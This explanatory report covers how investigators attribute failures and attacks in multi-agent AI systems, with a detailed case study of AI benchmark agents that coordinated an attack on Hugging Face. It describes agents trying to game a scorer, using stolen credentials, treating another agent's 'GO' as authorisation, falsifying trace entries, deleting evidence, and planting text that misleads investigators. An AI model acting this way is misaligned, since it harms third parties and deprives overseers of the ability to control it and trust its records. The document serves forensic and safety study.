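Some of the highest scores come from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose creators replayed recorded runs up to a chosen step and inserted one error there. Deng and colleagues' method found the right step in 80.3% of a sample of 300 such traces. But the benchmark is much easier than Who&When. When GLM-5.2 read whole traces at once, with no other help, it found the right step in 17.9% of traces on Who&When and 69.7% on this sample.

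Training on similar examples raises the scores further. Jin and colleagues trained a small network on a language model's activations to recognise failing steps. It found 91.4% of the planted errors after training on other runs from Who&When Pro. When trained on a separate collection of failures and tested on Who&When itself, it found the right step in 45.4% of short traces and 33.3% of long ones.

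One likely reason for the gap is that a planted error stands out in an otherwise sound run, whereas agents that fail by themselves often make several mistakes. Labels for planted errors are also more certain, because the researchers know which step they changed. The higher scores might be the better guide to attacks, since an attack is also inserted from outside, but an attacker, unlike the benchmark's creators, has a reason to make the insertion look ordinary.

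### Running the episode again

A model that reads a trace can only estimate what would have happened if a step had gone differently, but a replay can test it.

Causal Agent Replay, Shah's method that divides blame among steps by sampling, also tests steps one at a time. It restores the agent's full context at a given step, has the same model choose that step again, and lets the run continue to the end. After many repetitions, it compares the rate of bad endings with the original outcome and gives a confidence interval for the difference. An investigator can also force a particular action, change a tool's output, edit earlier messages, or substitute another model from that step on.

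The results need careful interpretation because redrawing one step also changes every later step. Suppose that R forwards planted instructions half the time, P turns such messages into jobs half the time, and the executors always obey. In the recorded run, R forwarded the instruction and P turned it into a job. If P chooses again, the file leaks in 50% of the new runs. If R chooses again, the file leaks in only 25%, because P has to choose again too. But redrawing a harmless step before R's message, such as a greeting, would also result in leaks in only 25% of runs, since R and P would both choose again afterwards, and the greeting would look as important as R's message if judged by the size of the effect.

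Shah picks the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, since this is the last point at which another decision could have rescued the run. Here, that step is P's. Zhang and colleagues pick the earliest decisive error, which is R's. Both rules are reasonable conventions for debugging, but they assign the same leak to different agents. The result of Shah's rule also depends on how P usually responds to such messages. If P obeyed every one, redrawing its decision would change nothing, and the blame would move back to R.

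Testing single steps is also misleading when a failure requires two errors together. Each step looks fully responsible if the other error stays fixed, but neither seems to matter if the replay redraws the other step too. Shah therefore uses the Shapley value to divide the effect between the steps in such cases. Shah tested this division in an artificial setting and also ran the method on an artificial model with a single pivotal step, which it identified. Neither test shows how accurate the method is on real agents.

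*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) corrects a step instead of redrawing it. For each step of a failed run, a language model writes three slightly edited versions that might fix the problem. The method then works out how the run would have continued from each one. A step scores 1 if at least one version turns failure into success, and 0 otherwise. In the leaked-file example, R and P would each score 1. Each executor would score 0, because correcting one leaves the other to send the file and the method cannot handle such interactions.

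Correcting a step avoids a weakness of both redrawing and COMA, which compare an agent only with its own habits. If R always forwards planted instructions, redrawing its step would only make it forward this one again. Any change in the outcome would come from later choices, so Shah's rule would never pick R's step, but Bonagiri and colleagues' method would still give it a score of 1. That score is more useful to a company that wants to know what to fix.

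Bonagiri and colleagues tested their method on single agents doing mathematics, programming, web searches and medical research. They report repairing 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). However, they could run the corrected version only for programming tasks, which account for 201 of the repairs. For the other 354, a model predicted that the correction would have worked. A successful correction also doesn't show that the corrected step caused the failure, because a capable model might solve the task itself and write the solution into a harmless step.

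To guard against this, Bonagiri and colleagues prefer the smallest successful edit and have two other models review each finding. The final score averages the replay result and the two reviews, and a step needs at least 1/2 to count as a confirmed cause. The reviewers can overrule the replay, because a step whose correction rescued the run scores only 1/3 if both reviewers reject the finding.

### What a replay needs

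Shah's method requires the same model, tools that are safe to use again, and the agent's exact context at every step, including its instructions, tool descriptions and all earlier messages. Hosted models can give different answers to identical inputs, even at settings meant to remove randomness. Shah found that a model running locally, one request at a time with a fixed random seed, gave identical outputs on repeated runs.

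A restored system can also differ from the original without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then restored each state and continued with a fixed program. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 restored runs differed from the original, and at 20%, 20 did. Yet the restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, because the saved state left out the position in the sequence of random numbers and every copy restarted from the same wrong place. Once they saved and restored that position too, all 24 runs matched the original.

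An investigator should therefore first replay the incident with nothing changed and compare the result with the recorded run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found several methods that replay agents from an intermediate point, including those of Shah and of Bonagiri and colleagues, but found no report of how faithful the replays were for any of them. It isn't clear how much this affects their findings. In the experiment, the final outcome was the same in all 24 cases because the program simply retried failed tools, with no language model involved. A language model might instead change its plan when a tool fails.

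Pakhomov and Nijkamp also list ways of changing what an agent sees without changing what it has done. One is to attribute the same message to a different source. For the leaked file, an investigator could replay P's decision with the instruction labelled as text from an outside document rather than a message from R. If P then refused, P's trust in R would have been part of the cause. In one experiment they cite, models openly corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared to come from the model's own reasoning.

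Even a perfect replay that changes only one thing at a time will miss over-determined causes, like the two executors. Sharma tested a remedy on 70 simulated payment cases, each with two planted message faults, either of which was enough to cause the loss. Repairing only one fault at a time never identified the cause, but searching for the smallest set of repairs that prevented the loss identified it every time.

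### When several answers are defensible

The accuracy figures all assume that each failure has one right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) tested this assumption by having three experts independently mark every step they thought had helped cause a failure, in 289 traces. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and one marked 56.1%. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. For example, one expert might expect a team to search the web first, while another would accept a team that started by writing code.

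In and colleagues then had models rank the steps and compared the rankings with the number of experts who had marked each step. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on traces from the hand-designed system, and random rankings scored 0.13. On traces from automatically designed systems, the scores were 0.79 and 0.31. Combinations of models from different developers usually did better than any single model. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks underestimated language models.

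This is only partly convincing, because the two benchmarks set different tasks. The experts for Who&When had to choose the single error that decided the outcome, whereas the other benchmark's experts could mark as many steps as they liked. Two people can disagree about which steps were poor and still agree on which one decided the outcome. The scores also aren't comparable, since a ranking earns credit for being roughly right. But the experts' disagreement undermines any claim that a method has found *the* cause when it has matched one label.

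Replay would settle some of these disagreements, because it can show whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure. It can't settle them when correcting either R or P would have prevented the leak. Experts who blame different agents are then both right about the facts, but they disagree about which agent should have stopped the instruction.

Besides diffuse causation, Reid and colleagues say causal attribution can fail because the record is incomplete or because the decisive step is hard to identify even in a complete record. They regard both as record-keeping problems. The Who&When results suggest that better records won't be enough to solve the second, since the models had the full conversation and still often chose the wrong step.

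### From honest mistakes to attacks

Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, treat attacks and ordinary failures as separate problems. They propose finding ordinary failures by having several models check a first model's verdict and using their criticisms to help retrain it. They also tried existing forensic methods for poisoning, which look for corrupted training data or malicious text in retrieved documents, but these did poorly on ordinary failures. They explain that attacks often leave detectable traces even when the attacker tries to hide them, whereas ordinary failures tend to build up from small missteps and poor coordination, with no clear origin.

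If they are right, attacks might be easier to trace than mistakes. This is plausible for the leaked file, where an investigator could find the planted instruction in the document. It is less plausible if the outsider controls an agent directly, because that agent can write its own messages and needs no planted text.

Researchers could test whether methods built for mistakes also work on attacks by running teams that include a deliberately malicious or deceived agent. They would need to count how often each method identified that agent and how often it flagged an agent that had acted in good faith. None of the accuracy figures above comes from such a test. Shah's demonstration is closer to an attack, because a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The method traced the failure to the step where the agent decided to issue the refund, not to the later step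 that carried it out. But this is a single illustration with simulated tools, so it doesn't give an error rate.

Existing collections of attacks can be misleading. Pakhomov and Nijkamp studied ActBench, a collection of 24,000 runs, to see which routes malicious text took when it led agents to act unsafely. In 84.9% of the successful attacks they could classify, the text arrived in a response from a service the agent had called. This doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous, because the benchmark's designers had used that route in 84.6% of the classified tasks. After adjusting for other differences, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no clear difference in how dangerous the routes were. A test of attribution methods could go wrong in the same way, because a method might learn where the designers usually put the attacker.

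These methods would be harder to apply to attacks, because the benchmarks consist of runs that failed at their task, and an attacked team may still do its task well. R could write an accurate report on the document and also pass on the planted instruction. A model looking for the step that spoiled the report would find nothing, so the investigator has to define the leak as the failure first. The methods also differ in what they can identify as the origin. Jin and colleagues consider only the agents' actions, whereas Guo and colleagues keep every recorded event as a candidate, so their method could in principle identify the moment when R opened the document.

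A malicious agent also need not do anything that looks like a mistake. If E2 worked for the outsider and P told it to send the file, E2 would behave exactly as an honest executor would. A model reading the trace would have no basis for telling the two apart, even if the trace were genuine. Since a trace contains whatever the agents received, the attacker could also plant a document for the investigator's model to read. It might include a plausible explanation that blames P, or an instruction to ignore R.

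Replay would be less vulnerable to persuasive text because it measures outcomes. But investigators can't redraw the decisions of an agent that runs on the outsider's computer. They could replace one of its messages with a harmless one, but they would have to guess how the agent would have responded to everything that followed. If they obtained the agent and it attacked every time, redrawing its decisions would only repeat the attack, and any change in the outcome would come from the other agents' later choices. They would have to substitute an honest agent, and the result would depend on how that agent behaved.

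## What could investigators attribute in the Hugging Face attack?

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had better records than most investigators can expect. A single company ran all the agents, kept traces of their actions and written reasoning, and let outsiders read about 1,300 of these traces. The investigators worked out whose agents they were and, for several of the main steps, which agents took them. They could not tell whether the attack would have happened without any particular agent.

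### The attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could hack. One was the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes the benchmark as 898 tasks based on real flaws in popular software, such as the Linux kernel. In each task, the agent has to exploit a given flaw to retrieve data called a flag. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to see the most the models could do. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each one to work alone, without internet access.

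Some of the tasks were impossible. On 8 July, stuck agents began leaving messages for one another in a software repository they all used. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, by METR's count. They soon found a way to work out the flags without exploiting the flaws. But some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to fool this check, and some turned to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

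On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials on the public internet. The next day, agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. By the time Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, they had run code on 41 of its data-processing servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* adds that, by Hugging Face's account, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed linked to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark.

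### Whose agents were they?

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company could not name the model. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, co-founder Thomas Wolf later explained that the security team saw many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy, and soon realised that this was no ordinary human attack. The agents' behaviour didn't show whose they were. Hugging Face wrongly suggested that the attacker had used either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an openly available model that had none.

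The company had plenty of evidence. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its later technical account, which covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters. Investigators recovered these actions from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used, then matched them with Hugging Face's own logs. The agents had launched much of the attack from a machine rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Like the woman in Arkansas in Lin's example, the customer had no part in the attack.

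The connection to OpenAI was discovered almost by accident. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to discover that agents were attacking its own systems, but nothing yet linked this to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

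Hugging Face therefore didn't learn whose agents had attacked it until a week after it shut them out, and nine days after they first ran code on its servers. The server name alone would have been weak evidence, because attackers often work through other people's machines, as these agents did at Modal. The clues were much stronger in combination, but the companies had to share what they knew to combine them. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation. An operator that wanted to stay hidden would not have asked its victim to replace the stolen credentials, as OpenAI did.

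### Matching messages to agents

Investigators couldn't tell from Hugging Face's logs how the agents had divided the work, so they relied on OpenAI's records for this. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 traces, most of them many millions of tokens long (tokens are the pieces of text that language models process). To find out who had written a message, they searched the traces for the action that posted it.

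The researchers first found that they were missing most of the evidence. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 traces that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They sampled 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack and could identify the senders of only three. OpenAI repeated this with about 300 messages and could identify who sent 25% of them, which suggested that the set of traces contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI provided almost 1,200 traces, most of them new to the researchers, from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The researchers drew a new sample of 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action and another six to an agent, leaving one unexplained.

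METR concludes that the agents in the final set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample alone, with one failure in 100, is also consistent with a figure slightly below 95%. Some traces end early and others lost some activity when an agent's virtual computer reset to an earlier state, so METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the activity. A reset also erased the agent's memory of that period, and one agent found messages it had written but had no record of sending. Even an honest agent could therefore have given investigators a false account of what it did.

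The larger set also let the researchers correct a mistake. They had first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project, but it was an agent's name. The agents chose their own names, and any agent could post under any name. At least one accidentally impersonated another. By matching messages to traces, the researchers established that each name usually belonged to one agent, which they could not have confirmed from the message board alone.

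The number of attackers also depends on the definition of an attacker. The figure of about 700 comes from a language model that searched every trace for attacks on Hugging Face or actions that clearly helped them, such as looking for credentials. Some of the agents counted may have taken part only briefly.

### What particular agents did

METR traced several of the main steps to individual agents:

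| Time (UTC) | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | PHASEONE10841 | Started the main message board |
| 9 July, about 08:00 | PHASEONE10841 | Suggested looking for Hugging Face credentials |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | 38148c | Found working credentials and posted them |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | 38148c | Got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal files |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | JAN183411 | Ran commands on a Hugging Face server, then helped coordinate the attack |

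OpenAI's technical report puts the last three steps within minutes of these times. Both accounts rely on OpenAI's records, so the match isn't independent confirmation, and they differ on some details. METR reports that 38148c found two working credentials, while OpenAI counts 14. OpenAI also describes an agent that had worked out how to run commands on the servers but had not yet run any. An agent then used the same method. If these were two different agents, JAN183411's breakthrough may have depended largely on the other agent's work.

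The most prolific organiser was a second PHASEONE agent, which had the same task as the first, a larger budget and a copy of the first agent's notes. During its active periods, it sent about 10% of assignments on the board. Its share fell from close to 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July. Of 30 agents the researchers picked at random, nine had received an assignment that came from this agent, in some cases through an intermediary. A sample this small is consistent with a true share of about 15% to 50%.

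The second PHASEONE agent was not one of the main coordinators of the attack, although these figures make it look like the leader. Most of the assignments it sent were about fooling the ExploitGym scorer. It sent some related to Hugging Face, then seemed to drop that work when it turned up nothing useful. An investigator who ranked agents by the number of assignments they sent over the whole period would have overstated its part in the attack.

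An assignment also does not show why an agent joined. METR had language models read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label their reasons for joining. The reasons included access to the scorer or information about it in 97 cases, but a direct assignment or division of labour in only 25. Most of these agents therefore seem to have joined without being ordered to, though coordinators may have decided what they did afterwards. The researchers did not check the labels in detail.

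In some cases, a message clearly influenced what an agent did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that sought to run code on Hugging Face's systems but noted in its reasoning that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure without authorisation. It paused, then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Both agents were causes of the action, and neither had authority from OpenAI to attack anyone.

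The same agent could both advance the attack and restrain it. An agent using the name 38148C, probably the one that found the credentials, vetoed another agent's plan to email a dataset's owner and ask for access. It objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the other agent dropped the plan. The Shapley value could account for this veto only if the investigator's measure of harm included what would have happened without it.

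### Would the attack have happened without any one agent?

Nobody has tested what investigators could attribute in the Hugging Face attack. Replaying the attack would be the obvious method, but OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal model that powered about 95% of the attacking agents. METR could not use it, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. A replay with GPT-5.6 Sol would have shown how a different model behaved. Even with the internal model, investigators would have needed to run hundreds of agents at once against a copy of Hugging Face's systems with the original flaws.

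Removing any one of most of the 700 agents would probably have made no difference. By the afternoon of 11 July, hundreds of agents were doing similar work with shared tools, so one could have replaced another, like E1 and E2 in the leaked-file case. The effect of removing one of the few agents that took the early steps is harder to judge.

There is a good deal of evidence that other agents would have taken those steps eventually:

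- Agents in OpenAI's training runs had been leaving messages for one another since May. In July, another message board was in use about five hours before PHASEONE10841 posted its first message.
- OpenAI's technical report describes agents in other runs that found exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, including six on a single day.
- Agents often had the same idea independently. Two invented personal mailboxes on the message board about five hours apart, apparently without the second knowing of the first.
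- Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

The last figure shows how willing the agents were to join an attack that was already succeeding, not whether they could start one. Some refused, calling the attack unethical in their reasoning, so even agents built on the same model did not all respond the same way.

The timing suggests that 38148c was harder to replace. After it posted the credentials, other agents spent most of a day trying to create accounts, asking for access to private datasets and running into obstacles. 38148c itself found the way in 19 hours later. The share of the board's agents that took part then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Having many agents also did not guarantee success. Hundreds worked on ways to fool the scorer but had not found a general method by 13 July.

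If another agent had found the same flaw a day later, the delay might also have mattered, because far fewer agents would have been left to exploit it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, some 21 hours after 38148c's breakthrough, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at once. METR doesn't know why but suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs.

This sudden stop is also the closest thing to an experiment on the coordinators, because it removed all eleven agents that METR's analysis had identified as the most important ones, including JAN183411. Activity fell, but the remaining agents took more of Hugging Face's credentials later on 12 July and copied source code on 13 July. None of the eleven was necessary to keep the attack going by then. They may still have been necessary earlier, because the remaining agents could use access and methods that others had already shared.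 The fall in activity doesn't show how much the coordinators mattered, because many other agents stopped at the same moment and the search had produced little about the scorer.

Halpern's 2015 definition of a cause partly makes up for the missing replay, because it lets an investigator hold the other agents' actions fixed as they actually happened. If no other agent supplied usable credentials and the later steps relied on those from 38148c, then 38148c was a cause of the attack as it happened, even if another agent would have found credentials the next day. But this finding wouldn't establish whether stopping 38148c would have kept Hugging Face's servers safe. The evidence suggests that stopping it would more likely have delayed the attack than prevented it, although a delay of one day could have made the attack much smaller.

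### Causes other than the agents

Investigators have more direct evidence about some of the conditions OpenAI created. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. Impossible tasks may not fully explain why agents used the board, because agents that spent more effort on reasoning were also more likely to use it.

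Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. In a training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and their unauthorised communication became more serious. In such cases, credit assignment reinforced the actions that earned the reward, as designed, but the reward was given for the wrong behaviour.

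After the attack, OpenAI tested the effect of one of its own decisions. It measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The result is preliminary and comes from the company that made the decision, but the test compared behaviour with and without a possible cause, which nobody has done for any of the 700 agents.

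The company also says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That system wasn't running on these tests. Whether an alert would have prevented the attack depends on how staff would have responded, and their response to an earlier alert is discouraging. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the shared repository as a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. Another team had noticed similar activity in late May. When the agents overloaded the repository in early July, the leaders responsible for the response did not recognise the importance of the messages.

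Other companies and people also created conditions for the attack. Users had exposed their credentials, and both the repository software and Hugging Face's dataset processing had unfixed flaws. Several of these conditions may have been necessary, like R and P in the leaked-file case. An investigation limited to the agents would have missed the causes that people could most easily change.

### How reliable are the accounts?

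Agents falsified entries in at least 96 (about 7%) of the traces METR studied. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Unless the two reports refer to different logs, this is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because OpenAI supplied the traces that contained the false entries.

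The traces gave no exact times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 checks, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Errors like that could change which agent appears to have done something first. Even with exact times, people could disagree about what came first. OpenAI dates the first message-board entry to 16:01 on 8 July, about seven hours before METR says the main board started. METR describes PHASEONE10841 creating test entries for about seven hours before it wrote a message for others, which probably explains the difference. Whether the other message board came first may therefore depend on whether those tests count as the start of the main board.

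A larger problem is that language models did most of the analysis. The researchers used about $400,000 worth of access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages, far more than three people could check in six days. One analysis agent missed a lot of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of traces. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying. When an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers were also relying on a model that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught one.

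The commercial models that Hugging Face first tried for its analysis refused to process the attackers' commands, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from a hacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours when it would usually have taken days.

The accounts also differ in what they attribute. OpenAI's reports mostly attribute actions to models. According to them, the internal model drove the attack, while agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took actions such as reproducing a method for running code on the servers and copying private data into a public dataset. This helps in deciding which model to withdraw or retrain, but it can't distinguish between hundreds of agents that share one model. Hugging Face worked from the agents' actions and inferred that they were looking for solutions to the benchmark.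 METR could also read the agents' reasoning, and found that about 60% of the 100 agents mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Looking for solutions and looking for the scorer could produce much the same actions, so Hugging Face might never have learned the difference from its logs.

Outsiders later found evidence that did not come from either company. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September 2026, reconstructs parts of the attack from fragments of code that the agents had left in public web links. The researchers decoded more than 80,000 pieces of code. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched material from its own investigation, but hadn't known about this collection of links, which had been public for more than two months. The code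 shows that agents searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for information about their test and tried to delete evidence.

This provides a check on what the companies disclosed and adds to the account from METR, which found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people. The agents also tried to evade automated checks, so deleting evidence doesn't prove they were hiding from people. The decoded code is better evidence of what the agents attempted than of which agent attempted it. Investigators would probably still need OpenAI's traces to match a piece of code to one of the 700 agents.

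It remains unclear how unusual the attack was. METR's investigation did not cover whether it was part of a wider pattern. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November 2026, California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 incidents. IBTimes UK notes that no court has tested the allegations and that the figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks.

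## Can the record be trusted when the suspects produce it?

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to work with traces in which some agents had falsified entries. Other agents also have opportunities to falsify their records. In an operating system, the audit trail is written by the kernel, the core program that controls the others. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) compares operating systems with AI agents that wrote their own transcripts, in files that their own tools could change. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a cybersecurity centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology considers this a gap and wants logs that agents can't tamper with.

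Sardianos and colleagues designed the recording part of HANSARD, the system that would score causes by replay, to address this problem. They consider three kinds of adversary. The first is an outsider who can plant text but can't alter the logs, as in the leaked-file case. The second is an agent that expects an investigation and writes messages to make itself look innocent. The third controls part of the logging system and can omit, reorder or invent entries. Ordinary logs may be good enough against the first, but not against the other two.

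### What a record has to contain

A record of the leak would need to identify which executor sent which copy. It would need integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the entries, and completeness, meaning that none is missing. It would also need to link events, because even a perfectly preserved log might show that P received forty messages and issued one job without showing which message led to the job.

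*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five questions that an auditor must be able to answer: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. The policy question shows why the log's fields must be chosen carefully in advance. If a manager has to approve any file that leaves the company, but the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the agents broke the rule, however many events it contains.

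Two proposed measures assess how well a record traces responsibility. Each action has a chain of parties that runs from whoever carried it out back to the principal who started the work. Attribution completeness is the proportion of relevant actions for which the record preserves the whole chain. Attribution chain depth is the average number of parties that an investigator can recover, starting from the one that acted.

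Suppose an employee asked R to report on the document, and P kept no log. The executors' logs show that their job came from P, but nothing shows why P issued it:

| Action | Full chain | What the record preserves |
|---|---|---|
| R's message | R, employee | R, employee |
| P's job | P, R, employee | P |
| E1 sends the file | E1, P, R, employee | E1, P |
| E2 sends the file | E2, P, R, employee | E2, P |

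One missing log breaks three of the four chains, so attribution completeness is 1/4. The average chain depth is (2 + 1 + 2 + 2)/4 = 1.75, compared with 3.25 for a full record.

Even a perfect score would be misleading here, because each chain ends with the employee, who only asked for a report, and none includes the outsider. The measures work best when every action follows from a genuine request, and an attacker who plants text breaks that condition.

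Nian and colleagues offer only indirect evidence, with no measured values of either quantity for any system. Their scanner found 617 security problems in six well-known open-source agent projects, and they argue that projects with such basic flaws are unlikely to keep trustworthy records. They also tested their own tool, which checks every tool call before it runs and signs a record of it. That record identifies the agent that made the call but only part of the chain that led to it.

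### Tracing influence backwards

Computer security has an older method for linking events, the provenance graph, which is built from logs and shows which process, message or file influenced which other. Sardianos and colleagues trace the approach to BackTracker, which King and Chen presented in 2003. An investigator starts with a suspicious file or process, and BackTracker works backwards through the operating system's records. It might find that one program wrote the file, and that a second program, which had received data from an outside address, started the first.

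The graph contains everything that could have contributed to the intrusion, usually far more than actually contributed. An operating system can record that a program read one file and later wrote another, but not whether the contents of one affected the other. To be cautious, an analyst can assume that everything a program writes depends on everything it has read so far. For a program that runs all day, such as a web browser, almost everything then seems to depend on almost everything else. Researchers call this dependency explosion. Lee and colleagues reduced it in 2013 by dividing a program's run into separate units of work, so that an output depends only on inputs to the same unit.

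Dependency explosion is worse with language models, because any text in a model's context might affect anything it writes afterwards. Suppose R reads 200 documents in a day without clearing its context, and sends P a message after each one. The last message could depend on any of the 200 documents. Over the day, there are 20,100 possible links between documents and messages, although R may have used only one document for each message. The company could remove most of these links by giving R a fresh context for each document, but R could then no longer use the earlier ones.

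Operating-system records also don't capture influence through language. They would show R's software opening the document, exchanging data with the model and sending P a message. These events would look the same whether R wrote an honest report or passed on the planted instruction, because the difference is in the message's wording. If all four agents ran inside one program, the operating system might not record their messages to one another.

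Sardianos and colleagues therefore propose a graph that includes pieces of text as well as agents, model calls, tool calls, messages, stored memories and principals. Text that arrives from one source at one time counts as a single piece, so the planted document would be one item rather than hundreds of separate words. Software would then look for later messages with similar wording or meaning. Investigators with access to the model's internals could also estimate which text it drew on most.

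These estimates would only help investigators decide which links to test. To get usable evidence, they would have to remove a piece of text and replay what followed. For the leak, they would remove the document from R's context and check whether R still wrote to P. Over-determination can defeat this test too. If the outsider had planted the same instruction in two documents, removing only one might change nothing.

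### Altered entries and missing entries

Hashes and signatures can protect logs against later changes. A hash is a short value calculated from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different hash. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved an entry. *InterSAGE* (2026) describes a design in which software outside the agent holds the key, and each entry contains the agent's identifier, the action and its details, the session, and the hash of the previous entry.

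P's log of the leak might look like this, with hashes cut to four characters:

| Entry | Event | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R's message arrives | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | P creates a job to send the file | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | P gives the job to E1 | a94b | 3d20 |
| 4 | P gives the job to E2 | 3d20 | f865 |

Suppose somebody changes the sender in entry 1 to a manager. The entry's hash is no longer 7c1e, so it doesn't match the value stored in entry 2. To hide the change, the forger would have to recalculate every later hash and sign all the entries again. A forger who had the key could do that, so some designs regularly publish the latest hash where the forger can't change it. Once f865 is public, a rewritten log would end in a different hash.

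These checks don't show that the log is complete. If the software had never recorded R's message, the log would start with P creating the job. Every hash and signature would still be valid, and P would appear to have decided on its own to send the file. Dropping the last entry before anyone published its hash would likewise remove E2 from the log. A signature doesn't show that an entry is true, either, because an agent that controls its own key can sign a false one. Nian and colleagues add that signing an old log doesn't show whether anyone changed it beforehand.

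Sardianos and colleagues' remedy is to number the messages on each channel, such as the one from R to P. If the record contains messages 17, 18 and 20, an investigator knows that message 19 is missing. The gap doesn't reveal what message 19 contained, but it could trigger an alarm as soon as message 20 arrived. If message 19 were the last one on that channel, no gap would appear.

Numbering also fails if a dishonest recorder assigns the numbers, because the recorder could drop a message and give its number to the next. Sardianos and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent this within a single organisation. It can be detected when another organisation keeps its own record. If R belonged to a supplier, the supplier's log might show twenty messages sent while the company's showed nineteen received. Investigators couldn't tell from the two logs alone which was wrong.

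When there are no logs, the text may help identify which agent wrote it. Nian and colleagues describe a way to give each agent's word choices a faint statistical pattern that someone with the right keys can detect later. In tests with four to six agents, the method matched 82% to 87% of the words and word fragments to the right agent. In a harder test with all the agents' identifiers removed, it scored 21% to 24%, compared with at most 4% for other methods. Nobody has shown that the pattern survives a deliberate attempt to remove it, and text from an outsider's own agent wouldn't carry one.

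### Recording agents from outside

HANSARD would take recording away from the agents. Separate programs called witnesses would record events at five points that an agent can't avoid if it is to act:

| Recording point | What it would capture in the leaked-file case |
|---|---|
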